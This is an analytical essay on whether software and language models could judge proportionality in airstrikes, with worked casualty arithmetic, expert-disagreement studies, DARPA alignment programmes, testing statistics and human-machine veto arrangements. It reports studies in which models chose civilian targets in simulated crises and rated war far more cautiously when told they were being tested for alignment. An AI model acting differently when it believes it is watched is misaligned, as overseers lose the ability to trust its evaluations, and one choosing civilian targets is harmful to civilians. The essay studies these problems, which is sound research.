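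The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4. The expected number of soldiers' deaths that the bomb would prevent is 4 × 0.15, or 0.6. The attack would therefore cause 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, civilian deaths for each soldier's death it prevented.

One officer would accept up to one civilian death for each soldier saved, so she approves the attack. She thinks a commander owes soldiers protection, and that the gunmen chose to fight from a house. The other would accept at most one civilian death for every two soldiers saved, so he refuses. He thinks soldiers take on risks that a family at home never agreed to. Both have the facts and the arithmetic right. A third officer might accept two or three civilian deaths for each soldier saved, because the law prohibits only excessive harm, and harm can be greater than the advantage without being excessive.

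| Part of the decision | In this case | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian harm | 0.4 deaths | Software, if its probabilities are well calibrated |
| Expected advantage | 0.6 soldiers' deaths prevented | Partly software, but a commander has to say what else destroying the gun would achieve |
| Highest acceptable rate | 1 or 0.5 civilian deaths per soldier saved | A person, beforehand |
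| Whether the attack exceeds the rate | 0.67 is below 1 but above 0.5 | Software |

The calculation includes another value judgment besides the rate. Multiplying 0.2 by 2 treats a one-in-five chance of killing two people as no worse than a two-in-five chance of killing one, and some officers would disagree.

Better information could lead both officers to the same decision. With these numbers, he refuses if the chance that the civilians are inside is above 15%, and she refuses if it is above 30%. If a low pass over the house lowered the estimated chance to 5%, both would approve, and if the pass raised the estimate to 50%, both would refuse. Software that estimated occupancy well could therefore settle whether to attack in many cases without anyone having to decide which officer is right.

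*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that software could also find the weights. In its example, an autonomous weapon has reliable scores for "force protection" and "proportionality" and derives the weight of each from simulated scenarios. The simulations can show how the options differ, but not how much danger to a civilian is justified to protect a soldier. The example also assumes a reliable proportionality score, and producing that score is much of the difficulty in judging whether civilian harm is excessive.

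### The argument that no machine could do it

Critics of autonomous weapons often hold that a machine can't make the comparison at all. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit.
2. Whether harm is excessive depends on circumstances that nobody could list in advance.
3. The legal standard is the judgment of a reasonable commander.
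4. Therefore, a machine cannot make this judgment.

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a political scientist at the Hebrew University, defends the claim about units in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. He says that converting military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths would require multiplying by some coefficient, and "nobody can actually say what this number should be". *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* also calls the proportionality principle "a singularly subjective and indeterminate legal standard".

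Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli legal scholar, thinks commanders can narrow the gap by expressing the military advantage in lives saved wherever possible. This is easier when an attack protects a patrol under fire than when it targets a distant headquarters. But the two officers had already measured both the advantage and the civilian harm in lives, and they still disagreed about how many civilian deaths each life saved could justify. Kremnitzer also suggests that commanders ask how many deaths among their own civilians they would consider justified if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. This question is a useful check on bias, but it too needs a person to answer.

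The lack of a common unit for civilian harm and military advantage is as much a problem for pilots as for machines. If it made comparing the two impossible, nobody could apply the proportionality rule. If pilots manage without a unit by comparing each case with others they know, software might learn to imitate their judgments from examples.

*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) defends the claim about context, arguing that over-reliance on computational models risks displacing the contextual, qualitative judgment that a lawful decision requires. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly objects to statistical inference replacing qualitative judgment. A programmer would miss some circumstances. For example, the house's cellar may have become the village clinic last week, or the bridge that the patrol was fighting to reach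 may have just collapsed, so that the gun guarding it no longer matters.

This is a serious objection to a rule-based program like Arkin's governor, though the pilot may not know about the clinic either. The objection is weaker against a language model, which can take in a new fact stated in ordinary words and change its answer. Researchers can test whether the new answer is sensible.

Speed can also remove human judgment from the process. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the United States credits AI targeting aids with generating about 1,000 targets a day in Iran. One officer who spent ten minutes considering each target would need about 167 hours to review a day's list.

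The "reasonable military commander" standard comes from cases and commentary rather than the treaty's text. The ICTY committee that reviewed the Grdelica strike thought harm and advantage should be weighed as such a commander would weigh them. The Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs, an Israeli think tank, describes one reading of proportionality that favours the civilians at risk and another that favours the interests of the state. It prefers a third, which respects the field commander's professional discretion within some limits. If the law defers to commanders because they are trained and responsible professionals, that reason does not obviously extend to software.

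However, a court uses this standard to assess a decision from the outside. It considers whether a reasonable person with the same information could have made that decision, and it could apply the same test to one that came from software. Under Article 57, a commander who relied on software would still need good grounds for thinking that its decisions were ones a reasonable commander could make. (Who should take the blame if they are not is a separate matter.)

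Scholars also disagree about whose judgment of what is reasonable counts. Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen, American specialists in the law of war, criticised a survey for asking lay people about proportionality instead of military experts. The researcher defended the choice in a reply on Just Security, but agreed that real decisions often take context into account. If the views of ordinary people matter too, even software that perfectly matched the views of officers would be incomplete.

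Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises imply that no formula produces the right rate and that somebody has to choose one, but software might still be able to apply a rate chosen by a commander or imitate the choices of experienced officers. The argument also assumes that people make this judgment well enough to serve as the standard.

### How far experts agree

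Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) tested that assumption experimentally in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*. They published the work with two further authors in the European Journal of International Law as *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020). The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had written on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American lay people.

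Each participant read about an imaginary war in which one country had invaded another without justification. Two weeks in, the defending country could attack either the invader's military headquarters, which had considerable strategic value, or a fairly small air base of tactical value. Both were next to a densely populated area. The defender had no way to gain the same advantage with less harm, and the opportunity would probably be gone the next day.

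Participants who considered the target legitimate then decided how many civilian deaths would be acceptable. They could answer none or almost any number, name a limit, or say that they had no reasoned answer. The table shows the limits they named.

| Group | Median limit, headquarters | Middle half of answers | Median limit, air base | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
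| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Lay people | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

If planners had expected the attack on the headquarters to kill 100 civilians, at least a quarter of these officers would have had to call it disproportionate, and at least a quarter could have approved it. The averages are further apart than the medians because a few people gave very large numbers. The officers' average limit for the headquarters was 11,448.

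As a modest test of agreement, the researchers proposed that the width of the middle half of the answers shouldn't exceed the median. They divided the academics and officers by nationality, and no group passed for either target. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a width 1.15 times the median, and American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 times, both for the headquarters. The American experts tended to set higher limits than the others and to agree less among themselves. Combat experience made no substantial difference to the officers' answers.

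The experts did better in other respects. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the lay people did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. Changing irrelevant details, such as the order of the two cases, affected the academics' answers but had no detectable effect on the officers'. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016), an earlier experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, also found that judgments about targeted killings responded to relevant facts. Experts seem to know which facts should raise or lower the limit, but not what the limit should be.

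Kremnitzer, who wrote a response to the study, attributes part of the disagreement to different estimates of the military advantage. The scenario described the headquarters only as having "considerable strategic value", so one participant may have pictured the war ending a month sooner and another a few days of confusion. Unlike the two officers at the house, the participants hadn't agreed on the facts, so the experiment can't show how much of their disagreement comes from how they weighed civilian harm against military advantage.

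The numbers also come from a minority, since only 99 of the 234 officers and 66 of the 289 academics named a limit for the headquarters. Naming a limit is also harder than deciding about a particular attack. Officers with limits of 30 and 200 agree about every attack that they expect to kill fewer than 30 civilians or more than 200. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan themselves say that experts can reliably recognise extreme cases, but that most real attacks fall somewhere in between.

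The exact figures may not apply to close air support, where the targets are smaller and the military advantage is often the survival of particular soldiers. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article on the experiment's philosophical implications, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. The article doesn't repeat the experiment.

People may also go wrong before they make the comparison. Danielson (2024) used five studies to test whether people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, and so worry less about collateral damage. An officer who makes this assumption may apply a strict rate but count too few civilians.

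Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar who also responded to the study, thinks it had the wrong focus. In his view, the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders take precautions, not by setting a maximum number of deaths. Commanders have to gather the information a reasonable commander would, plan to reduce the harm, warn civilians if they can, leave the decision to whoever knows most about its effects, and investigate afterwards. He says that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of a disproportionate attack, the attackers had also failed to take all precautions. An inspector could check whether software had completed most of these steps, but two officers who had taken every precaution might still disagree about whether attacking the house would cause excessive civilian harm.

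### Language models and decisions about force

Armed forces already have a practical reason to learn how language models handle such questions. According to *LegAId*, a University of Amsterdam research project on AI legal assistants, the American military requires its officers to use a system called GenAI.mil, and the Dutch have their own model, DefGPT. Commanders might ask such chatbots to assess the legality of an operation they are planning.

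An openly unlawful request is an easy version of the problem. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, found that most of eight leading models refused such requests, though some did so less clearly and consistently than others. A request to bomb the house containing the machine gun isn't openly unlawful, so a model can't handle it just by recognising a forbidden type of request.

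Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three models choose military actions in 90 simulated crises. All three sometimes chose civilian targets, which breaks the rule of distinction regardless of proportionality. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall's measure of the civilian casualties that the models tolerated also rose, from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

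These rates don't describe current systems, because the models are now old and were general-purpose versions not adapted for military use. The difference between the models is more likely to remain relevant, because a military that picks one model over another may also be picking a different tolerance for civilian deaths, intentionally or not.

A more recent experiment shows that adding a single sentence to a prompt can change how a model weighs the facts. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 current models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high or low chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times as written and ten times with the sentence "You are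 tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

The extra sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the ratings of all 20 models fell. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 once it was added. Across the models as a whole, however, Chupilkin found no clear increase in the relative weight of civilian deaths. The main change was that the chance of success and domestic support counted for less.

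Starting a war is a very different decision from bombing a house. The scenarios also described deaths only as "low" or "high", so we can't tell from them what rate a model would apply. Still, the extra sentence gave the models no information about the war. Even if engineers standardized the wording of a weapon's instructions, what a frightened controller says over the radio would still vary. A model that seems suitably careful in an announced safety test may also weigh the same facts differently in use.

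*Poli-Bias* (2026) tests consistency another way, by giving a model the same attack twice and changing only the names of the countries. In one example, a 2,000-pound bomb aimed at a single suspected militant kills 106 civilians. The model rates how severe the violation is, and its rating should be the same whichever country dropped the bomb. Most experts would probably condemn such an extreme attack, so the example is a better test of bias than of judgment in close cases.

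Neither Drinkall nor Chupilkin compared the models' answers with those of officers or lawyers. A test that compared only the numbers would be easy to pass. Any limit between 30 and 200 deaths for the headquarters would fall within the middle half of the officers' answers, so a program could pass by picking numbers at random from that range. A better test would also require the program to allow more deaths when the military advantage is greater, and to give the same answer when someone rewords the facts.

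### Limits that commanders set in advance

If software can do the arithmetic but has no right to decide how much civilian harm a military advantage justifies, a commander could set that rate before the mission. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, proposed something similar in 2013. He doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage properly on their own, but thought their operators could program a cautious maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. The American casualty cutoff was a partial precedent, although exceeding it didn't by itself rule out a strike.

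The difficulty is that the military advantage can change after the commander has set the limit. For example, the officer who accepts one civilian death for each soldier saved sets a limit of 0.6 expected civilian deaths for an attack on the gun, because the bomb would prevent 0.6 expected deaths among the soldiers. The expected number of civilian deaths in the house is 0.4, which is below the limit, so the software may release the bomb.

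Five minutes later, the soldiers crawl behind a thick wall, and each one's chance of dying falls to 2%. The bomb would now prevent only 0.08 expected deaths and would kill, on average, five civilians for each soldier saved. The officer would refuse, but the software still compares 0.4 with 0.6 and releases the bomb. A pilot who heard on the radio that the patrol had reached cover would at least have a reason to ask the officer again.

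A fixed limit can also be too strict. Suppose instead that the gunmen start shooting more accurately and each soldier's chance of dying rises to 40%, while a neighbour reports that more people may be in the house, so the expected number of civilian deaths rises to 0.8. The bomb would prevent 1.6 expected deaths among the soldiers, which works out to half a civilian death per soldier saved. The officer would approve the strike by her own rate, but the software holds fire because 0.8 is above the limit of 0.6.

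She could avoid both errors by programming the rate and letting the software update the advantage. But the software would have to estimate how much danger the soldiers were in and how much the gun mattered to the commander's plan. If its estimate didn't account for the wall having made the patrol safe, it would make the same mistake as before. A fixed limit doesn't require this estimate, but it goes out of date when the situation changes.

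The limit could also expire after a few minutes, or as soon as the patrol moves or the gun stops firing, unless someone renews it. This would have stopped the attack once the soldiers were behind the wall. But if the radio failed during heavy fire, the patrol would lose its air support when it needed it most.

The limit would also depend on who set it. In the experiment, Israeli officers tended to accept fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. With human crews, the protection given to two neighbouring villages might depend on who was on duty. A shared limit would apply equally to both, and lawyers could debate it before it was used. But if the limit were too high, both villages would lose the protection a stricter officer might have given them.

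Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggest that armies might hold back from attacking in doubtful cases unless they are fighting for national survival. For a machine, this would mean a low limit. They acknowledge that holding back has a moral downside too, since it can leave people exposed to enemy attack. With a limit of 0.3, the software would hold fire and leave the four soldiers to wait the full ten minutes for help.

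A limit on each attack doesn't limit total deaths either. Twenty attacks, each with 0.4 expected civilian deaths, would kill an expected eight civilians even if every attack were within the limit. A commander who learned after the third attack that a family had died might set a stricter limit for the rest of the day, but the software would keep applying the old limit until somebody changed it.

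## How to test whether a machine matches a human

Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the US Air Force, told a roundtable in July that people should hand the decision to kill over to AI once it is "doing a better job of deciding who to kill" (Stassis, 2026, *'Let the AI do it'*). To apply that condition, somebody has to define "a better job", choose the people to compare the software with, and run enough trials to detect a difference.

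### Three meanings of a match

Software could match a good pilot by making the same decisions, by making each kind of error no more often than the pilot does, or by doing as well in the rare cases that are hardest. Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting another.

In a hypothetical test, a pilot and three programs judge the same 1,000 proposed attacks. Based on the facts, 100 of the attacks should be aborted and the other 900 are justified. Ten of the 100 are hard cases that were not in the pilot's or the programs' training, such as a wedding party firing rifles into the air.

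| | Pilot | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the pilot | – | 98% | 89% | 86% |
| Wrongful releases, out of 100 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Wrongful aborts, out of 900 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 180 |
| Wrongful releases in the 10 hard cases | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

Program A agrees with the pilot most often, but in all 20 cases where they differ, it bombs people the pilot would have spared. Program B makes the same number of errors of each kind as the pilot, but it gets every hard case wrong. Program C does best in the hard cases and rarely releases wrongly, but it aborts one justified attack in five. It makes eight fewer wrongful releases than the pilot and 135 more wrongful aborts, so it is the better choice only if a wrongful release is at least 17 times as bad as a wrongful abort.

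It would be odd to demand perfect agreement. *Developing Algorithms That Make Decisions Aligned With Human Experts* (2022), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, notes that two seasoned leaders may decide differently in the same situation. A second good pilot might agree with the first no more often than Program B does.

Software can also reach the pilot's decision for a different reason. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates decisions from reasons in an online study of everyday dilemmas. Each participant met three AI advisors. One matched both the decision that the participant's values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. The study measured which advisor people preferred, not which was more accurate, but a weapons test also needs to separate decisions from reasons. If one program aborts because it has detected a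 child and another aborts because of an odd shadow, a test that scores only decisions will rate them equally, even though the second may not abort once the sun moves and the shadow changes.

### Which human sets the standard

If software replaced every crew in an air force, it would reduce total errors as long as it made fewer than the average crew. But a commander who could send the best crew would do worse by sending software that was only slightly better than average.

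The best crews are hard to identify. Suppose each of 100 crews has a 1% chance of wrongly releasing a weapon in any attack it should abort, and each faces 20 such attacks. About 82 crews will make no mistakes and look perfect, although they are no better than the other 18.

The pilot also works with a controller and often with analysts, so comparing a machine with the pilot alone can be misleading. In the first section's example, a pilot and a controller each missed one bad attack in ten, independently, so together they let through one in a hundred. If the pilot were replaced by software that missed only five in a hundred, but relied on the controller's coordinates and so failed only where the controller also failed, all five attacks would go ahead. The new team would make five times as many wrongful releases, even though the software misses half as many bad attacks as the pilot.

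The full decision chain isn't always a high standard either. In Uruzgan, a military lawyer saw no sign of hostility in the convoy, but his objection never reached the ground commander. Software could have done better than that chain while doing worse than the lawyer. A fair report would compare the software with the average crew, the best crews and the full chain, because each is a different standard.

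### How many trials

Suppose software has a probability p of releasing a weapon wrongly whenever the facts require an abort. The chance that it completes n independent trials without a wrongful release is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the software wrongly releases a weapon in 1% of trials on average, the chance that it gets through 299 trials without doing so is just below 5%. About 300 trials without a wrongful release would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the software makes one wrongful release, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 470 trials instead of 300.

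All 300 trials must be attacks that the software should abort. If only 5% of proposed attacks should be aborted, testers who used every proposed attack would need about 6,000 cases to get 300 such trials. Beyond these 300, the test must also include justified attacks, because otherwise a program that aborted everything would pass.

Comparing software with people takes many more trials. If their true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each side is roughly:

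n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance that the test will show a difference when the two rates are equal. The value 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 2% and 1%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials for each side.

A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the software matches a human crew. With 100 trials each, a crew with a 1% error rate and software with a 2% rate would usually be indistinguishable, so a manufacturer could make a claim of equality easier to support by testing less. A better test checks whether the software is worse than the crew by more than an agreed margin. If both have a true error rate of 1% and the margin is half a percentage point, this takes about 6,200 trials each. Giving both the same scenes can reduce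 that number if they tend to fail in the same ones.

The trials must also be independent of one another. Testers can turn one village street into 300 scenes by changing the light and the rain, but a program that mistakes a particular spade for a rifle may do so in all of them. A software update can also invalidate earlier results. Search (2026), a test pilot who has flown one of the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen, warns in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that even software with "ten thousand years of perfect training data" would go wrong if its latest update contained a bug.

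### When the enemy adapts

These calculations assume that future attacks will resemble the trials, but the enemy can change tactics. Suppose a program always aborts when it sees a child-sized doll on a fighter's back, and one test scene in 1,000 contains such a doll. The weakness adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the rate of wrongful aborts. Once fighters discover it, they can all carry dolls, and the patrol loses its air support. A pilot might also be fooled at first, but would probably become suspicious after the patrol described the dolls.

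Browne and colleagues argue that even simple deception can defeat AI, and that an air force can't collect the right training data before a war begins because it knows too little about the enemy. They cite IBM's Watson, which beat human champions on a quiz show in 2011. IBM invested more than $4 billion in applying it to medicine, then sold the business in 2022 for a fraction of that. Their comparison with driverless cars is weaker now that Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver in several American cities. But other drivers, unlike an enemy, don't usually look for ways to make Waymo's software fail.

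Search suggests using simulators to measure how reliably software performs each task, then checking how closely the training conditions and sensor data match those of the day's mission. He would classify tasks by how hard they are for the software, since a change that seems trivial to a pilot, such as an oddly shaped patrol area, may be hard for the software. He expects software to eventually control the aircraft from engine start to the return to base, "except for target selection and weapon employment".

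Testers could also have a team study the program and invent ways to fool it, then try the same tricks on crews. This would reveal some weaknesses, though the enemy may find others. Drinkall, who tested language models' military choices in simulated crises, considers such benchmarks necessary but says they can't fully predict how a model will behave in the real world.

### When experts dispute the answer

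In some scenarios, officers disagree widely about how many civilian deaths are acceptable, so their answers can't serve as a key for marking a program's decisions. Testers could leave out these scenarios, but the test would then skip many of the hardest decisions. They could accept any answer that some officer gave, but then almost any program would pass. Or they could choose one person and measure how often the program makes the same decision as that person.

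DARPA's In the Moment programme took the last approach. It aims to develop algorithms that people would trust to make decisions independently in difficult situations, especially battlefield triage, in which medics choose whom to treat first (DARPA, 2024). The programme planned to score how closely an algorithm's decisions align with a person's, and to use that score to predict whether the person would trust the algorithm (DARPA, 2022).

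For this programme, Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, such as fairness, risk aversion and a preference for saving the most people (*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, 2024). Each scenario offers choices that reflect a high or a low level of an attribute. They described the desired attribute to a language model and asked for a decision five times, then described the opposite and asked five more times. They counted the first five answers as votes for a choice and the other five as votes against.

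The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, initially made the desired choice about half the time. With the descriptions and the voting, it did so 83% of the time when the target was a high level of an attribute and 86% when the target was a low level. Another model, Falcon, ended below 50% for both, and its score for high levels fell from about 61%. These models are now old. The scenarios were also written to make the links between choices and attributes obvious, so the scores mainly measure how well a model followed a description of someone's values.

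A machine can follow someone's values and still decide badly. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The original model treats the thief first, but when researchers set it to reward moral merit, it treats the other patient first. Both decisions match somebody's values, but at most one follows the usual medical priority.

The programme's evaluators then tested whether alignment produces trust. Seawaves' *DARPA taps RTX to attune AI decisions to human values* describes a plan in which experts would judge a record of decisions without knowing whether a person or an AI had made them, which is a sensible precaution. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics. The evaluators measured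 each participant's tendencies, such as how strongly they favoured patients from their own unit, then showed participants decisions by AI systems that matched those tendencies to varying degrees.

When participants had to choose between a system aligned with them and an unadjusted one, they delegated to the aligned system 85% of the time. Alignment was much more weakly linked to their trust ratings, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.23, so it explained only about 5% of the variation in trust.

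The 85% equals the target for the programme's second phase, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, a company that builds the algorithms. That phase began in April 2025 and moved towards cybersecurity, although DARPA (2023) had planned to continue with mass-casualty triage.

The medical decisions in In the Moment differ greatly from a decision to release a weapon, because a medic knows that the patients need help, whereas a pilot has to work out who the people are. Also, people's preference for software that shares their values is not evidence that the software makes fewer errors. A crew convinced that the Uruzgan convoy was hostile would probably have trusted a program that agreed.

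### Scoring ethical difficulty

A second DARPA programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind built with DARPA funding, though it doesn't mention ASIMOV. A simulated drone searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marked what it found. The researchers varied how well the targets were hidden, how many civilians were present and how close they were, which produced 215 setups at 12 levels of difficulty.

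The test rates the difficulty of each condition from 0 to 100 and gives the whole setup the score of its easiest condition. In the paper's example for detecting vehicles, the conditions are time of day, rain, fog and the drone's height. A flight at noon through the thickest fog would score only 10, because the light is good. Diller and colleagues chose this rule so that passing a test couldn't certify a drone for anything harder than it had faced. But the rule also gives some hard setups low scores.

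The method for combining scores can also raise a drone's score when it fails a check. In another example, a drone that passes all three checks scores 30, while one that fails the easiest check scores 50, because the failed check drops out of the calculation. A separate confidence figure falls from 100% to about 66% for the drone that failed, but a commander who looked only at the score would choose that drone.

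The simulated drone classified people and vehicles well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near civilians when it should have held off, even at low difficulty, and Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. Their listed conditions for engaging a target, such as confidence and views from several angles, don't mention bystanders, which may explain the failure. A test that measured only recognition and mission success would have missed this problem.

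REBAR resembles close air support more than triage does, since the drone has to hold back because of people nearby. But no friendly troops are in danger, so waiting does little harm. No crew performed the same task either, so the results can't show whether a human would have done better.

### Software against battle managers

In a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the US Air Force has directly compared software with battle managers, who decide which aircraft and weapons to use for which tasks. The software proposed plans for the battle managers to consider.

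| Trial | People | Software | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, mid-2025 | – | Planning about seven times as fast | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes to produce plans | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes, by one captain's account | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time, with his team using the tool | None |

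The two accounts of DASH 2 differ in emphasis. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that not all the software's plans would work, and described subtle errors such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says the software's accuracy was on par with people's, and adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Both accounts can be true if people made mistakes too. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, and if 30% of 6,000 are invalid, someone has to find and reject 1,800 of them.

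The most striking result is the gap between 97% and 48% in DASH 3, which Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The 97% is the score of the best of seven teams' tools, and picking the best overstates its ability. If seven tools were each right 90% of the time and judges marked 30 plans from each, the best would score about 97% on average by luck. That effect is far too small to explain the gap.

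The result of a test depends on which people the machine is compared with. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, said the organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training. The participants had an hour, about 20 pages of new material and unclassified substitutes for their usual data. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The software received the same briefing, but the winning company first reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the text for its program. The trial therefore showed that well-prepared software can beat people at an unfamiliar task, but not how it would compare with experienced crews doing their usual work.

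Later trials provide less evidence about accuracy. MASH combined three functions in one process: recommending actions against a target, matching weapons or other capabilities to those actions, and producing full plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis was still under way but that decisions were much faster. Developers sat behind the operators and changed the tools during the evaluation, according to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. The plans improved in the second week, but both the software and the operators had changed by then.

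Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which describes the latest sprint, doesn't give accuracy figures either. In it, Ohlund says that future experiments will include ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems would make the experiments more relevant to proportionality but harder to score.

These trials resemble the work of an operations centre more than the work of a crew about to release a bomb. The judges asked whether a plan was viable and tactically valid, but a plan can meet both criteria and still send an aircraft to bomb the wrong convoy.

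### A test of the release decision

No public test appears to have given crews and software the same release decisions in close air support and counted both mistaken releases and mistaken refusals to release, though armed forces may have run classified tests. The closest public study in subject is *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, whose example is an autonomous weapon deciding whether to engage. But its scenarios are synthetic, leave out operational detail, and include no human crew for comparison.

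Organisers could run a public test without dropping a bomb. They could fill a mock village with actors playing fighters and families, vary the danger to a patrol, and have a real controller request each attack. A crew and the software would receive the same video, target briefing and radio calls, and each would record its decision before seeing the other's. The organisers would know who was in every house, so they could identify wrongful aborts as well as wrongful releases. Running the software silently alongside crews on real missions could provide more varied scenes, but the organisers would seldom learn who was in a house that a crew spared.

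If the mock village ran 20 attacks a day, and the facts required the crew and the software to abort half of them, collecting 2,300 cases that required an abort would take 230 days.

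## Sharing the decision between a person and a machine

An air force with a good crew and good software could use both, with each checking the other. How well this works depends on who can start an attack, who can stop it, and what happens if the person doesn't answer in time.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a pilot and a program are both watching video of the house with the machine gun. The table lists four ways to divide the decision between them, and the errors each one reduces or increases compared with a pilot deciding alone.

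| Arrangement | If the pilot does nothing | Error it reduces | Error it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: the program advises and the pilot consents | No release | Either, if the pilot follows good advice | Either, if the pilot follows bad advice |
| Supervised release: the program acts unless the pilot stops it | Release | Wrongful aborts caused by delay or a lost radio link | Wrongful releases that the pilot is too busy or too late to stop |
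| Machine veto: the pilot consents and the program can only block | No release | Wrongful releases | Wrongful aborts |
| Shared abort: once a person has approved the attack, the pilot or the program can stop it | The attack continues unless the program stops it | Wrongful releases, including those where civilians appear late | Wrongful aborts |

With a machine veto, the program can't start an attack, so a badly flawed one can't bomb anyone by itself, though it can leave a patrol without support. Shared abort is closest to present practice, in which either the controller or the crew can call off an attack.

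If the pilot has time to check every attack, supervised release, a machine veto and a shared abort all let through only the attacks that neither the pilot nor the program stops. The three arrangements produce different results when the pilot is busy or the radio link fails.

### How the errors combine

Suppose the pilot and the program each miss 10% of the attacks that the facts require them to abort. If either can abort, such an attack goes ahead only when both miss it:

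combined miss rate = pilot's miss rate × share of those misses that the program also misses

If the pilot and the program each miss 10% of the time and their misses are independent, as in the first section's example of a controller and a crew, the combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If the program also misses half of what the pilot misses, the combined rate is 5%. If the two nearly always fail on the same scenes, the rate is close to 10%, and the program adds almost nothing.

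How much a pilot's errors overlap with a program's depends largely on what each can see. If both rely on the same camera, neither can see a family in a back room, however differently they interpret the picture. A camera at another angle or a phone call to a neighbour would reduce the overlap more than a second program trained on the same video.

If the pilot and the program each independently stop 10% of justified attacks, together they stop 19%. The pair does worst when both miss the same unjustified attacks but raise false alarms on different justified ones, which is quite plausible. Neither can see a family indoors, but a shadow may alarm the pilot in one attack and snow may trigger a false alarm from the program in another. The pair would then miss 10% of unjustified attacks, the same as the pilot alone, and stop nearly twice as many justified ones.

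In 1,000 proposed attacks, of which 50 should be aborted, the pilot alone would make 5 wrongful releases and 95 wrongful aborts. If the program's errors were independent of the pilot's, adding it would cut wrongful releases to 0.5 per 1,000 attacks and raise wrongful aborts to about 180. That is 19 additional wrongful aborts for each wrongful release prevented.

A veto confined to a few reliable checks, such as a match with the no-strike list, could cause far fewer wrongful aborts for each wrongful release it prevents. Suppose it caught only 30% of the pilot's wrongful releases but blocked just 0.5% of the justified attacks that the pilot would carry out. In the same 1,000 attacks, it would prevent 1.5 wrongful releases and cause about 4 wrongful aborts, or fewer than 3 for each release prevented. A veto can therefore be worth having even if the program would make release decisions poorly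 on its own.

These figures are for a pilot who checks every attack. The next table shows what happens if the pilot has time to check only half of them, again with independent errors of 10%.

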